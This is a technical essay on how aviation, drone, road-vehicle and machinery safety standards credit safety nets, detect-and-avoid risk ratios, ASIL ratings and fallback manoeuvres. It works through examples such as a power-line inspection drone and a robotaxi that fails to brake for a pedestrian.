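The commission replaced its policy in April 2010. Under the new policy, a safety net may be one of several mitigations for a hazard, but not the only one. The provider must explain the net's role without placing undue reliance on it, show what happens if it fails, test the change, and have both its users and the responsible authority accept it. Providers may also take the nets into account when determining the level of safety they have achieved.

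The last point distinguishes predicting whether a new design will be safe enough from counting what happened in service. If short-term conflict alert prevented a collision last year, that collision is not in the record, so anyone who wanted to exclude the alert's effect would have to guess how many collisions would have happened without it.

The policy allows safety nets as part of a combination of mitigations. For the design calculation, this is hard to reconcile with the explanatory text, in which EUROCONTROL tells providers that the system should remain tolerably safe without safety nets and that the nets "should not be mitigation means". If the design must pass without a safety-net alert, crediting the alert afterwards cannot change whether the design passes.

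One way to reconcile the two is to treat "tolerably safe" as a limit that is looser than the design target and applies only for short periods. The guidance partly supports this reading, because when part of the system fails, the provider can restrict operations, for example by increasing the distance between aircraft, until the system is tolerably safe again. In the invented example, the provider could plan for 0.75 collisions with the alert working and reduce traffic whenever the alert failed. But the provider would then be handling more traffic because it had an alert, and the policy rules out using an alert to increase capacity.

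The guidance also says that, in a quantitative assessment, safety nets should have their own numerical safety objectives but should not carry an important part of the overall risk. It does not say how large a part counts as important. A regulator could read this as allowing a small credit, or as requiring the applicant to show that the design passes without any.

ICAO's position on airborne systems is clearer. Its operational concept for air traffic management excludes collision avoidance systems from the calculated level of safety required for separating aircraft, but includes them in overall safety management. Annex 11 adds that whether aircraft carry these systems must not be a factor in deciding if an area needs air traffic services. So although TCAS can prevent a collision after separation has failed, carrying it is not grounds for reducing the separation.

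Since January 2020, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 has required air traffic service providers to judge each change to their systems against explicit safety criteria related to risk. It does not specify how much credit to give an alert.

### The risk ratio and its two parts

A drone has no pilot on board to look out of the window. It needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft and keeps the drone away from them, and regulators cannot demand that the drone be equally safe without it. Like the automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16, the system has to earn credit because there is little else to rely on. Developers express that credit as a risk ratio:

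risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system / near mid-air collisions without it

A near mid-air collision is an encounter in which two aircraft pass within about 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It stands in for an actual collision, which is too rare to count. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.3 means it reduces near collisions by 70 per cent.

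The collisions that remain have two origins. Some are unresolved, because the system missed the other aircraft, reacted too late or did too little. Others are induced, because the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had not manoeuvred. The ratio is the sum of both parts:

risk ratio = unresolved / total without the system + induced / total without the system

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 150 of those 1,000 still do, and so do 30 of the other 9,000. The risk ratio is (150 + 30)/1,000 = 0.18, of which 0.15 is unresolved risk and 0.03 is induced risk. The unresolved part corresponds to the demands not prevented in the earlier accident-rate formula. The induced part corresponds to that formula's needless activations, and here also includes manoeuvres that had a reason but increased the danger.

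Another system might reach a total of 0.18, with 0.08 from unresolved collisions and 0.10 from induced ones. A longer-range sensor could improve the first system considerably, but the second needs better decisions about when and where to turn. The total doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't show who bears the risk, since an induced collision harms people who were not in danger before.

Riedel describes how developers calculate the ratio. They build an encounter model from long-term observations of real traffic and use it to generate realistic encounters. They then simulate each encounter with and without the system. Correlated encounter models represent aircraft with transponders, at least one of which is probably in contact with a controller. Uncorrelated encounter models represent traffic without that coordination.

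The simulated encounters must include many that would end safely without the system, because induced collisions can be found only in these. A test set in which every encounter would otherwise lead to a near collision would give the second system in the example a ratio of 0.08 instead of 0.18.

### SORA: more credit where there is more traffic

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) applies the risk ratio to drone operations that are too risky for the standard rules but do not need full aircraft certification. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed SORA. Europe adopted version 2.5 through EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

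SORA starts from fixed limits on how often a drone may cause a mid-air collision. The limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, as in most uncontrolled airspace, and one per billion flight hours where controllers separate the traffic. These limits correspond to the existing safety level of crewed aviation.

The operator then determines an air risk class, from ARC-a (lowest) to ARC-d (highest). The initial class depends on altitude, on whether the airspace is controlled or segregated, and on whether the drone flies near an airport or over a town. Strategic mitigations, such as flying only at certain times or within certain boundaries, can lower the class. The resulting class determines how well the drone must detect and avoid other aircraft during the flight. The requirements cover five functions: detecting the other aircraft, deciding what to do,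 sending the command, executing it, and checking the result.

JARUS's annex on these tactical mitigations gives the following values:

| Remaining air risk class | Highest risk ratio | Tolerated loss of the function | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | None set | None set | None set |
| ARC-b | 0.66 | Less than once in 100 flight hours | The operator declares that the system is adequate |
| ARC-c | 0.33 | Less than once in 1,000 flight hours | The operator provides evidence |
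| ARC-d | 0.1 | Less than once in 100,000 flight hours | A competent third party verifies the evidence |

The middle columns separate how well the function works from how often it is lost. The last column covers how sure the authority can be of both. A larger claim therefore needs stronger evidence, whereas a LOPA credits every ordinary control-system layer with the same factor of 10.

SORA combines strength and certainty in its own term, robustness. The UK CAA's *UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA) methodology* (2024), a consultation on the British version, defines the level of integrity as how good a mitigation is at reducing risk, and the level of assurance as the degree of certainty about that. Integrity here is broader than in IEC 61508 because it includes effectiveness. Robustness is the lower of the two levels, so a highly effective system with little evidence behind it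 has low robustness, as does a weak system with strong evidence.

The required risk ratio should follow from the traffic:

required risk ratio = tolerable collision rate / collision rate without the system

With a limit of one collision in 10 million hours, a ratio of 0.66 is sufficient only if the drone would otherwise cause at most about 1.5 collisions in that time. A ratio of 0.33 allows for about three. But operators usually obtain the class from a description of the airspace, not from a measured collision rate. The UK consultation proposed using its flowchart for the initial class whether or not encounter-rate data are available. A developer may therefore apply a precisely measured risk ratio to an unmeasured level of traffic.

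### A worked operation: inspecting a power line

Flight Safety Foundation's *Closing the Gap Between Approval and Assurance* (2026) uses the example of a three-metre drone that inspects power lines beyond the remote pilot's sight. The drone carries a parachute and flies below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace over sparsely populated areas. The foundation roughly assesses the whole operation at level III on SORA's six-step scale of assurance and integrity, which combines ground and air risk.

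A flight at this height over rural land in uncontrolled airspace is normally in ARC-b, so the risk ratio may be up to 0.66. JARUS expects a system at this level to detect about half of all aircraft nearby. It accepts a simple response, descending to the height of the nearest trees or buildings in less than a minute, which is about as close as a drone in flight can come to a simple stop.

Suppose the operator installs a receiver that picks up the positions broadcast by other aircraft. In this example, which uses invented traffic figures, half of the local traffic broadcasts, and the descent resolves 90 per cent of the encounters that the receiver detects. The system then prevents 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of near collisions, which leaves 0.55. If induced near collisions add 0.02, the ratio is 0.57 and meets the requirement.

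The tolerated loss of the function hardly changes this result. If the receiver fails once in 100 flight hours and the drone keeps flying for half an hour each time, the drone is unprotected for 0.5 per cent of the time, which raises the ratio by about 0.002. As with the ship's evasive manoeuvre, the operator gains much more by detecting more traffic than by buying a more reliable receiver.

The same drone may fail the requirement in the next valley. If many aircraft there are crop dusters without broadcast equipment, so that only 30 per cent of the traffic broadcasts, the system prevents 27 per cent of near collisions. Including the near collisions it induces, the ratio is 0.75. The operator could add a radar or a camera, or avoid the hours when crop dusters fly. Over a town, the flight would normally be in ARC-c, where the limit is 0.33. The receiver would then have to detect more than 76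 per cent of the traffic, even if the descent worked equally well.

NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024), which reports flight tests of three sensors, concludes that the risk ratio must be assessed separately for each combination of sensor, drone system and airspace, including the airspace's traffic. A manufacturer's figure for the sensor alone therefore cannot establish the credit for an operation.

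### ASTM F3442 and the performance of human pilots

SORA sets the required performance but leaves open how a developer should achieve it. One detailed answer is F3442, ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). It covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots and have to avoid crewed aircraft. It sets limits on the risk ratio rather than prescribing a type of sensor. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), citing the 2023 edition of F3442, gives the limits for encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their position as 0.3 for near mid-air collisions and 0.5 for loss of well clear. Loss of well clear means coming within a wider safety distance, about 2,000 feet horizontally.

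The limit of 0.3 would satisfy SORA's requirements for ARC-b and ARC-c but not the 0.1 required for ARC-d, which is outside the scope of the 2025 edition. The edition also assumes that the drone encounters crewed aircraft at most once every four days on average. If it encountered them twice a day, the same ratio would allow eight times as many near collisions, and the ratio would have to fall to about 0.04 to keep the risk unchanged.

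ASSURE, a group of American universities that does research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), investigated whether 0.3 and 0.5 are reasonable. Its benchmark was the performance of two pilots looking out for each other. A drone has to match the pair's performance on its own, because the pilot of a crewed aircraft can seldom see a small drone and will not help avoid it.

The researchers used data from 137 pilots, collected over two projects at Delta State University. In the second project, the pilots wore glasses that recorded their eye movements, and learned the true purpose of the flight only afterwards. They spotted a light aeroplane in 55 of 60 encounters, a helicopter in 33 of 79, and a drone with an 18-foot wingspan in 22 of 50. The researchers fitted these observations to a model of visual search:

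probability of seeing the aircraft = 1 − exp(−β × Q)

Q is the other aircraft's apparent size, adjusted for haze and summed over the encounter. It grows quickly as the aircraft approaches, because apparent size rises with the inverse square of distance. β describes how attentively the pilot searches, and its estimated value was 2,859 ± 486.

The researchers then simulated encounters in which a pilot who sees the other aircraft waits for a set delay and turns. These are some of the results for two Cessna aircraft:

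| Simulated pilots | Risk ratio, loss of well clear | Risk ratio, near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| One avoids, standard turn, 12-second delay | 0.817 | 0.775 |
| Both avoid, standard turn, 12-second delay | 0.650 | 0.584 |
| Both avoid, standard turn, 6-second delay | 0.617 | 0.444 |
| Both avoid, turn three times as fast, 6-second delay | 0.481 | 0.297 |
| Both avoid, more attentive (β = 4,081), standard turn, 6-second delay | 0.529 | 0.309 |

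In the standard case, adding a second attentive pilot reduces the near-collision ratio from 0.775 to 0.584. This is close to the square of 0.775, the ratio expected if the two pilots failed independently. The relation changes with the delay, the turn rate and the types of aircraft.

ASSURE concludes that the results support the limits of 0.5 and 0.3. It relies on the last two rows, which assume unusually sharp turns or unusually attentive pilots so that the benchmark errs towards safety. With the standard delay and turn, two pilots achieve 0.584, almost twice the 0.3 limit. A drone that meets F3442 would therefore do much better than a typical pair of pilots, at least in this model. The study shows that 0.3 is a demanding limit by human standards, but it does not show that 0.3 is the right limit.

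The results are also not precise to three decimal places. ASSURE attributes them to a set of 10,000 encounters, of which 2,709 would end in a near collision if nobody reacted. But apart from rounding, every near-collision figure in the results table is a multiple of 1/320. That fits the study's smaller set of 100 encounters, which contains 32 near collisions, with each encounter simulated ten times. The figure of 0.297 would then mean 95 near collisions, compared with 320 if nobody reacted, all from a small number of different encounters. Such a sample cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0.25 or 0.35.

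### How developers show compliance

A developer who follows F3442 needs to show that the complete system, from the sensor to the drone's turn, stays within the limits. The evidence combines simulation with flight tests that check the simulation. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) sets out test methods and the data to collect. NRC Canada regards flight testing as the ultimate validation because it covers both the parts and their integration.

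The limits are modest enough for flight tests to provide direct evidence. By the formula for failure-free demands, nine successes in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system leaves fewer than 30 per cent of encounters unresolved. The limit of 0.1 that SORA requires in ARC-d would take 29 successes in a row. The encounters would have to be independent and typical of the traffic, and the crews would need a safe way to stage them, for example by adding a vertical offset that the drone's software ignores.

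Induced collisions take more effort to rule out. In ASSURE's larger set, 7,291 encounters would pass without a near collision. To keep the induced part of the ratio below 0.03, the system may turn at most 81 of them (1.1 per cent) into near collisions. Demonstrating this takes about 270 harmless encounters with no induced near collision. Testing only dangerous encounters may take a week of flying, but it doesn't measure this part of the risk.

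Traffic may also change after approval. ASSURE expects that more drones will make encounters more frequent and that the simulations may need to be repeated. F3442 defines a measure for collisions between two drones but does not yet set limits for it. SORA 2.5 also leaves such collisions to a later version. A drone can therefore have a well-supported risk ratio for crewed aircraft but no credited protection against other drones.

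### European and American rules in 2026

Europe uses SORA to derive requirements from the risk of each operation. In April 2026, the Flight Safety Foundation wrote that the FAA's proposed Parts 108 and 146 would instead set specific technological requirements for large-scale drone operations. An American operator might then need a particular type of equipment, while a European operator would have to meet a particular risk ratio. Fixed equipment rules are easier to check, but they give developers less reason to build systems that perform better than required.

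The foundation also found a gap between approving an operation and keeping it safe. SORA determines whether an operation is acceptable before it starts. The foundation's standard for remotely piloted aircraft relies on regular audits afterwards, which it suggests authorities could use as a guide when overseeing approved operations. For the power-line drone, an auditor could compare the share of local traffic that broadcasts its position with the share the operator assumed. If that share had fallen from 50 to 30 per cent, then even if the drone had not changed, the operation would no longer meet its risk ratio.

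## Road vehicles: setting the requirement before counting the safeguards

Under SORA, the airspace determines how well a drone must avoid other aircraft, and the operator then shows that the drone's system is good enough. Car makers follow a similar order under ISO 26262, the version of IEC 61508 for electronic systems in road vehicles. They first rate each dangerous situation as if the vehicle had no protection of its own against it, so even a highly capable autonomy function gets no credit in the rating. The rating sets a requirement, and car makers can then use the autonomy function to meet it.

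### Severity, exposure and controllability

The analysts list the ways in which a vehicle function could go wrong, for example by steering when it should not, and combine each one with a driving situation. ISO 26262 calls the combination a hazardous event. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the three scales on which they grade it:

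| Factor | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E0: the situation almost never arises | E4: it arises very frequently |
| Controllability | C0: people can generally avoid the harm | C3: avoiding it is difficult or impossible |

If none of the grades is zero, the analysts add the three numbers. The sum gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL):

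| Sum | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less, or any grade of zero | QM |

QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary engineering practice is enough. Above QM, lowering any grade by one step lowers the requirement by one level.

For each event with an ASIL, the analysts write a safety goal, such as preventing unintended steering, and every part that serves the goal inherits its level. The level determines how rigorously the developers must work and how often random hardware faults may violate the goal. Schildbach gives the maximum rate as one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D and one in 10 million hours for ASIL B and C.

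An ASIL rating does not include a risk reduction factor, whereas a LOPA records a credit for each safeguard. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 26262 merges risk reduction and integrity when it determines the ASIL. A developer therefore can't claim a risk reduction factor of 100 for an evasive manoeuvre and 10 for a stop.

### What the rating leaves out

Under ISO 26262, safety mechanisms that are planned or already present in an earlier model "shall not be considered" in the rating (quoted in Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018, *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*). The rating is meant to determine how dependable those mechanisms have to be. If the analysts assumed a dependable safeguard from the start, the rating would come out low and would then permit a less dependable safeguard than the one they had assumed.

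Analysts may, however, credit some help from outside the system. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) cites a clause under which analysts presume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly. When analysing the steering, they may therefore assume that the brakes work. Analysts also take people's reactions into account through the controllability grade. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, point out that this grade may include only what the driver and other road users do. Analysts have to include any other favourable circumstance in the description of the situation, where it may lower the exposure. For example, a fence that keeps pedestrians out of a depot's driving lanes makes encounters with them rarer.

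Both allowances can be abused. A developer could declare the emergency braking to be a separate system and then presume that it works. That claim would hold only if the two systems were sufficiently independent, and the braking would still need its own requirement. A developer could also describe situations too narrowly. Bagschik and colleagues warn that a very detailed situation is rarer, so it gets a lower exposure grade and a lower ASIL. If analysts split "pedestrian in the road" by weather, light and type of road, each variant might drop from E4 to E2, which would lower the requirement by two levels even though pedestrians were in the road as often as before. A reviewer should therefore add the variants up again.

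### When no driver can intervene

In an ordinary car, the driver is the most important safety measure outside the system. If the lane-keeping function drifts gently towards the edge of the lane, the driver can correct the steering, so the event may be graded C1 or even C0. Schildbach expects the grade generally to rise to C3 in automated vehicles, because the occupant may be unable to drive. The change from C1 to C3 alone raises the requirement by two levels.

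Switching off a faulty function is also not enough to make a driverless car safe. Schildbach describes it as a tacit assumption of ISO 26262 that a vehicle is safe once the faulty function is off. That holds as long as a driver can carry on without the function. A driverless car has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a fallback state, so some of its autonomy functions have to keep working despite the fault.

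### Failure to brake for a pedestrian

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody at the controls drives through a city at 50 km/h. A pedestrian steps into the road and the driving software does not brake. The designers plan a separate lidar-based emergency braking function, which they expect to stop the car in most such cases.

The analyst at first rates the hazard without counting the planned braking. The collision could be fatal (S3), pedestrians cross in front of the car on almost every trip (E4), and neither a driver nor the pedestrian can be relied on to prevent the impact (C3). Wrongly counting the braking at this stage might lead the analyst to consider the event easy to control and grade it C1.

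| | Planned braking left out | Planned braking counted first |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C3 | C1 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 |
| Requirement | ASIL D | ASIL B |
| Hardware failures allowed | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 10 million hours |

The colleague's version allows ten times as many hardware failures and a less rigorous development process. If the colleague trusted the emergency braking more and chose C0, the result would be even worse. The event would be rated QM, and no safety requirement would apply to the braking function, even though C0 was chosen because that function was considered dependable.

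In the correct version, the developers assign the rating first, then count the emergency braking as a means of avoiding the collision. ISO 26262 lets them split the ASIL D requirement between two elements, a step called decomposition. For example, the main driving software and the emergency braking could each be developed to ASIL B. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement by itself.

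The second condition is that a safeguard must meet the requirement by itself. If the lidar detects pedestrians early enough to stop the car from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h, emergency braking fails this condition, and the developers may not use it for the split. They can lower the car's speed, improve the braking function or develop the main software to ASIL D. An evasive swerve must meet the same condition. It gets no extra credit for being more sophisticated than braking, but it may qualify in situations where braking comes too late.

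The colleague who started with ASIL B could then split that requirement between two elements at ASIL A. This would credit the emergency braking twice, first for lowering the rating and again for sharing the requirement.

### Three published analyses

Companies seldom publish their ratings. Three published analyses cover very different vehicles. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) rates a driverless truck that shields road workers. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) rates delivery vans guided by a depot's sensors and computers between loading, washing and charging. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, with simplified examples. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request.

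| Analysis | Operation | Ratings | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolte and colleagues | Motorway hard shoulder, up to 12 km/h | QM to ASIL D | "Safe Halt", braking to a standstill |
| Pandey and colleagues | Depot, in speed ranges up to 25 mph | QM to ASIL C | Full stop |
| Werling and colleagues | Motorway traffic jams, up to 60 km/h | ASIL B in the main example | Stop in the current lane if the driver does not take over |

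The road-works truck follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder. Stolte and colleagues first gave a high rating to the goal of not crossing the line into the traffic, and that rating applied to the cameras, the software and the steering. They then separated sudden full turns from other steering errors. A sudden full turn would send the truck across the motorway, which they graded S3, E4 and C3, for ASIL D, so a mechanism that limits the steering angle has to prevent it. With the limit in place, the truck would drift into the next lane at only about 0.4 metres per second, slowly enough for other drivers to react, and the goal of not crossing the line fell to ASIL B.

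Counting the planned steering limiter is not circular, because the limiter lowered one rating only by taking over the ASIL D requirement. A limiter is also much easier to develop to ASIL D than a system that has to recognise lane markings.

Obstacle detection, the most demanding task for the truck's perception, was rated only QM. A person standing between the truck and a broken-down car could be severely injured (S2), but such a situation is uncommon (E2) and the person can step aside (C1). This rating resulted from the truck's low speed and did not depend on how well its perception system worked. The team had originally wanted the truck to drive around obstacles using the right-hand traffic lane, but dropped the idea as too difficult for the project's resources.

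Their ratings of Safe Halt show how much the value of a stop depends on where it happens. A needless stop on the hard shoulder is not a hazard. A needless stop on the lanes where traffic joins or leaves the motorway is rated QM, because drivers there can generally brake in time. But if the truck switched to Safe Halt while a person was driving it in a convoy at up to 90 km/h, the vehicle behind could run into it, so this is rated ASIL B. Failing to enter Safe Halt when needed is also rated ASIL B.

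Pandey and colleagues identified eight hazardous events in the depot, all collisions with pedestrians. When vans stay below 10 mph and access for people is restricted, five of the six safety goals are QM and the sixth, limiting speed and acceleration, is ASIL A. Speed limiting, the depot's sensing and its emergency stop all rise to ASIL C when vans travel at 10 to 25 mph and people walk freely. Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with slow vans and restricted access, which is a legitimate use of measures outside the system.

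For fast vans among pedestrians, their ASIL B rating of the goals for on-board obstacle detection and braking is harder to defend. It assumes that the van's automatic emergency braking keeps the event partly controllable. But that braking needs a signal from the same obstacle detection, as well as working brakes, so it cannot help when either has failed. Without this credit, the controllability grade would be one step higher, giving ASIL C.

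The timing of the stop also needs review. A van brakes if it has lost contact with the depot for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues justify this delay by saying that a van at 15 mph travels 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It travels about 20 metres. A delay of 1.5 seconds would fit their reasoning, but even that leaves no distance for braking.

### Putting a number on the requirement

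Werling and colleagues calculate how often the function may fail as well as rating it. In their main example, another car has stopped partly in the BMW's lane, and the BMW must not hit it. They use the formula:

injury rate = rate of the situation × P(no adequate reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

The situation arises once in 50 hours of operation, a collision is certain without a reaction, and one collision in ten is fatal. If this situation may cause at most one death in a billion hours, then:

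P(no adequate reaction) ≤ 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may therefore fail to react in at most one encounter in two million. This is stricter than SIL 4, whose band ends at a PFD of 10⁻⁵. ISO 26262 grades the same event S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four levels. The ASIL prescribes how to prevent faults in hardware and software, for example by testing every branch of the code. It does not limit how often a fault-free camera may overlook the other car, so a developer who stopped at ASIL B would have no requirement for this more likely failure.

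By their method, demonstrating 5 × 10⁻⁷ directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving. They propose a design in which radar, camera and lidar each check the distance to the obstacle, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it. A single missed detection then cannot prevent the stop, nor can a single false detection cause it. A separate safety goal covers needless emergency braking.

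Voting reduces the amount of data each sensor channel needs if the channels seldom fail together. In another example, the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If they fail independently, the estimated chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters. For the final result, Werling and colleagues measure what the channels have in common, such as difficulty with stationary objects, and include it in a simulation rather than relying on independence.

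The simulation of the partly blocked lane, with invented data, gives 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries an hour. The limit for all situations together is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate assumed for human drivers, so this one situation exceeds it more than sevenfold. Reacting faster would cause more false braking, and a lower top speed would make the function unavailable too often. The proposed solution is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, where the obstructing cars come from. This reduces the risk by restricting normal driving, without changing the emergency function.

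The rules do not allow the ASIL B requirement to be split here, although three channels would seem ideal for this. Each channel sometimes misses an object, so none meets the requirement by itself, and all three have to stay at ASIL B. Werling and colleagues would like a revised standard to accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and missed detections combine. That seems reasonable, because protection they can demonstrate does not count under the current rule. They acknowledge that experts would first have to agree on the assumptions behind the analysis.

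### When the function works as designed but is not good enough

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) explicitly excludes nominal performance from its scope. If low sun dazzles a camera and the robotaxi misses a pedestrian, every component may still be working as designed.

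ISO 21448 covers such functional insufficiencies under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It is therefore largely about effectiveness, while ISO 26262 is largely about integrity. Developers look for the conditions that trigger the insufficiencies, here the low sun, and for the situations in which the result is dangerous. They then improve the function or restrict its use, test it again and keep watching for new problems once the vehicles are on the road.

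When a driver is on board, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 have clearly separate roles, as Werling and colleagues show with a lane-keeping function. The driver cannot control a violent steering movement, so a limiter developed to ASIL D prevents it. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the drift is rated QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, the developer might accept one such drift per 1,000 hours and confirm that rate on the road. Confirming it with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a drift.

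Without a driver, the gentle drift may be as dangerous as the violent one, and only perception can prevent it. The perception system therefore needs a high integrity level and a very low rate of missed detections. ISO 21448 suggests dividing an acceptable accident rate for the vehicle into requirements for its parts, but Werling and colleagues consider it vague about how to do this. *Risk Management Core* finds that the standard mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating the risk itself.

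### What the newer standards add on evidence

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning, shifting much of the attention from program code to training data and development tools. But Werling and colleagues note that it assumes the target for a learned component, such as the permitted error rate of a pedestrian detector, has already been set. Its recommended methods also do not vary with the ASIL, so developers get no guidance on what additional evidence to collect at a higher level.

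ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems. It succeeded ISO/TR 4804. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) describes that earlier document as guidance on designing safety and cybersecurity into Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Evidence for the whole system has to include how the detector interacts with the brakes, the fallback functions and the traffic, because a good detection rate does not help if the car brakes too late.

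UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires an assurance case, which it calls a "safety case". Shinde and colleagues call the standard non-prescriptive and list fallback performance among the topics the argument must cover. A developer can therefore claim that a pull-over works better than a stop, but the standard sets no default value for that claim.

### Stopping in the lane or reaching a safer place

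A car that cannot continue normally can stop where it is or try to reach the hard shoulder. Suppose that a car standing in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit before someone recovers it, and that the chance on the shoulder is 1 in 10,000. The pull-over succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends with a stop in the lane. All these figures are invented. The chance of an accident is then:

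- **Stop in the lane:** 0.001
- **Pull-over:** m + 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = m + 0.00019

Here m is the chance that the manoeuvre itself causes a collision. The pull-over is safer as long as m is below 0.00081, or about 1 in 1,200. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,700 pull-overs without a collision. These would have to include pull-overs by cars with the faults that trigger the manoeuvre, since a car with a failed side sensor is worse at changing lanes. Incidents like that of the Cruise robotaxi, which moved off with a pedestrian underneath it, also count towards m.

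In a slow traffic jam, the advantage is smaller. If the chance of being hit in the lane is only 1 in 5,000, m must be below 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000. A stop in the lane is therefore easier to defend for BMW's traffic-jam function than for a car at full motorway speed. It can still go wrong. Werling and colleagues mention a car that loses control of its steering on a slippery road and tries to brake to a standstill, but the slippery road also weakens the brakes. They treat frequent fallback manoeuvres as relevant to safety and describe a team that analyses every such manoeuvre in the customer fleet and can have the function switched off on particular stretches of road.

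Shinde and colleagues propose grading fallbacks from T0, a seamless transfer to a fully redundant system, to T3, no achievable fallback. A pull-over that usually works could reach T1, while T2 covers uncertain fallbacks, including those that may only stop the car in its lane. Shinde and colleagues compare the grade claimed for the design with the grade the evidence supports in a given place. If the claim is T1 but the shoulder is blocked and the car can only stop in its lane, the evidence supports only T2. The developer then has to qualify the claim, collect more evidence or keep the car off such roads.

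The evidence includes how quickly the car detected the fault, when it reached its fallback state, where it stopped, and a lower confidence limit on its success rate. This is good evidence to support credit for a pull-over. However, Shinde and colleagues present the grades as part of controllability. An analyst who used a good grade to lower the ASIL could not also count the same fallback as a means of meeting it, because that would repeat the circular reasoning from the pedestrian example.

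### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists the main text as UN Regulation No. 185 and gives its scope as cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles.

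The regulation relies on a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of that technical regulation as avoiding explicit performance metrics. The January draft required driving at least as good as that of a competent and careful human driver. Neither approach assigns a fixed credit to a stop or a pull-over, so the manufacturer has to justify the choice in the safety case.

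The UN drafts call the fallback state a "mitigated risk condition". *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 comment from the engineering organisation SAE, identified a gap in the draft's reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach this condition when necessary, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and the draft did not define an unsafe stop location. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend would count as a success. Manufacturers would also not have to report conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre, which are early warnings about the value of m.

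A success rate based on such reports would overstate how well both fallbacks work. It would also hide the main advantage of a pull-over, because it would count a stop on the shoulder the same as a stop in a fast lane. GlobalAutoRegs records further amendments to the fallback requirements in the June version. In September, the responsible working party was still reviewing a revised draft of the guidance on interpreting the rules.

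## Industrial machines, mobile robots and mining equipment

Machine builders, like car makers, rate a hazard as if the planned safety function did not exist, and the rating determines how reliable that function must be. Most of their machines are safe once they stop, so a function that does more than stop the machine is less useful in a factory than on a ship. Robots that balance on two legs are an exception, as are haul trucks that may not be able to stop in time on a wet mine road.

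### The order of measures and the required level

ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, puts protective measures in a fixed order. Designers first remove or reduce the hazard, for example with a weaker motor or a vehicle route that avoids walkways. They then guard against what remains with fences, sensors and control functions. Warnings, training and instructions come last. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), legally requires the same order. It also treats an emergency stop device only as a backup to other safeguards.

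Stopping and evasive manoeuvres both belong to the middle step, so a designer who wants a warehouse truck to steer around people should first ask whether people need to be on its route. A fence along a walkway protects them without requiring proof of the truck's detection rate.

For each safety function in the control system, designers then find the required performance level (PL), usually with the risk graph in ISO 13849-1. The graph asks three questions about the danger:

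| Possible injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid the harm? | Required PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or brief | Possibly | a |
| Slight | Seldom or brief | Hardly | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Possibly | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Hardly | c |
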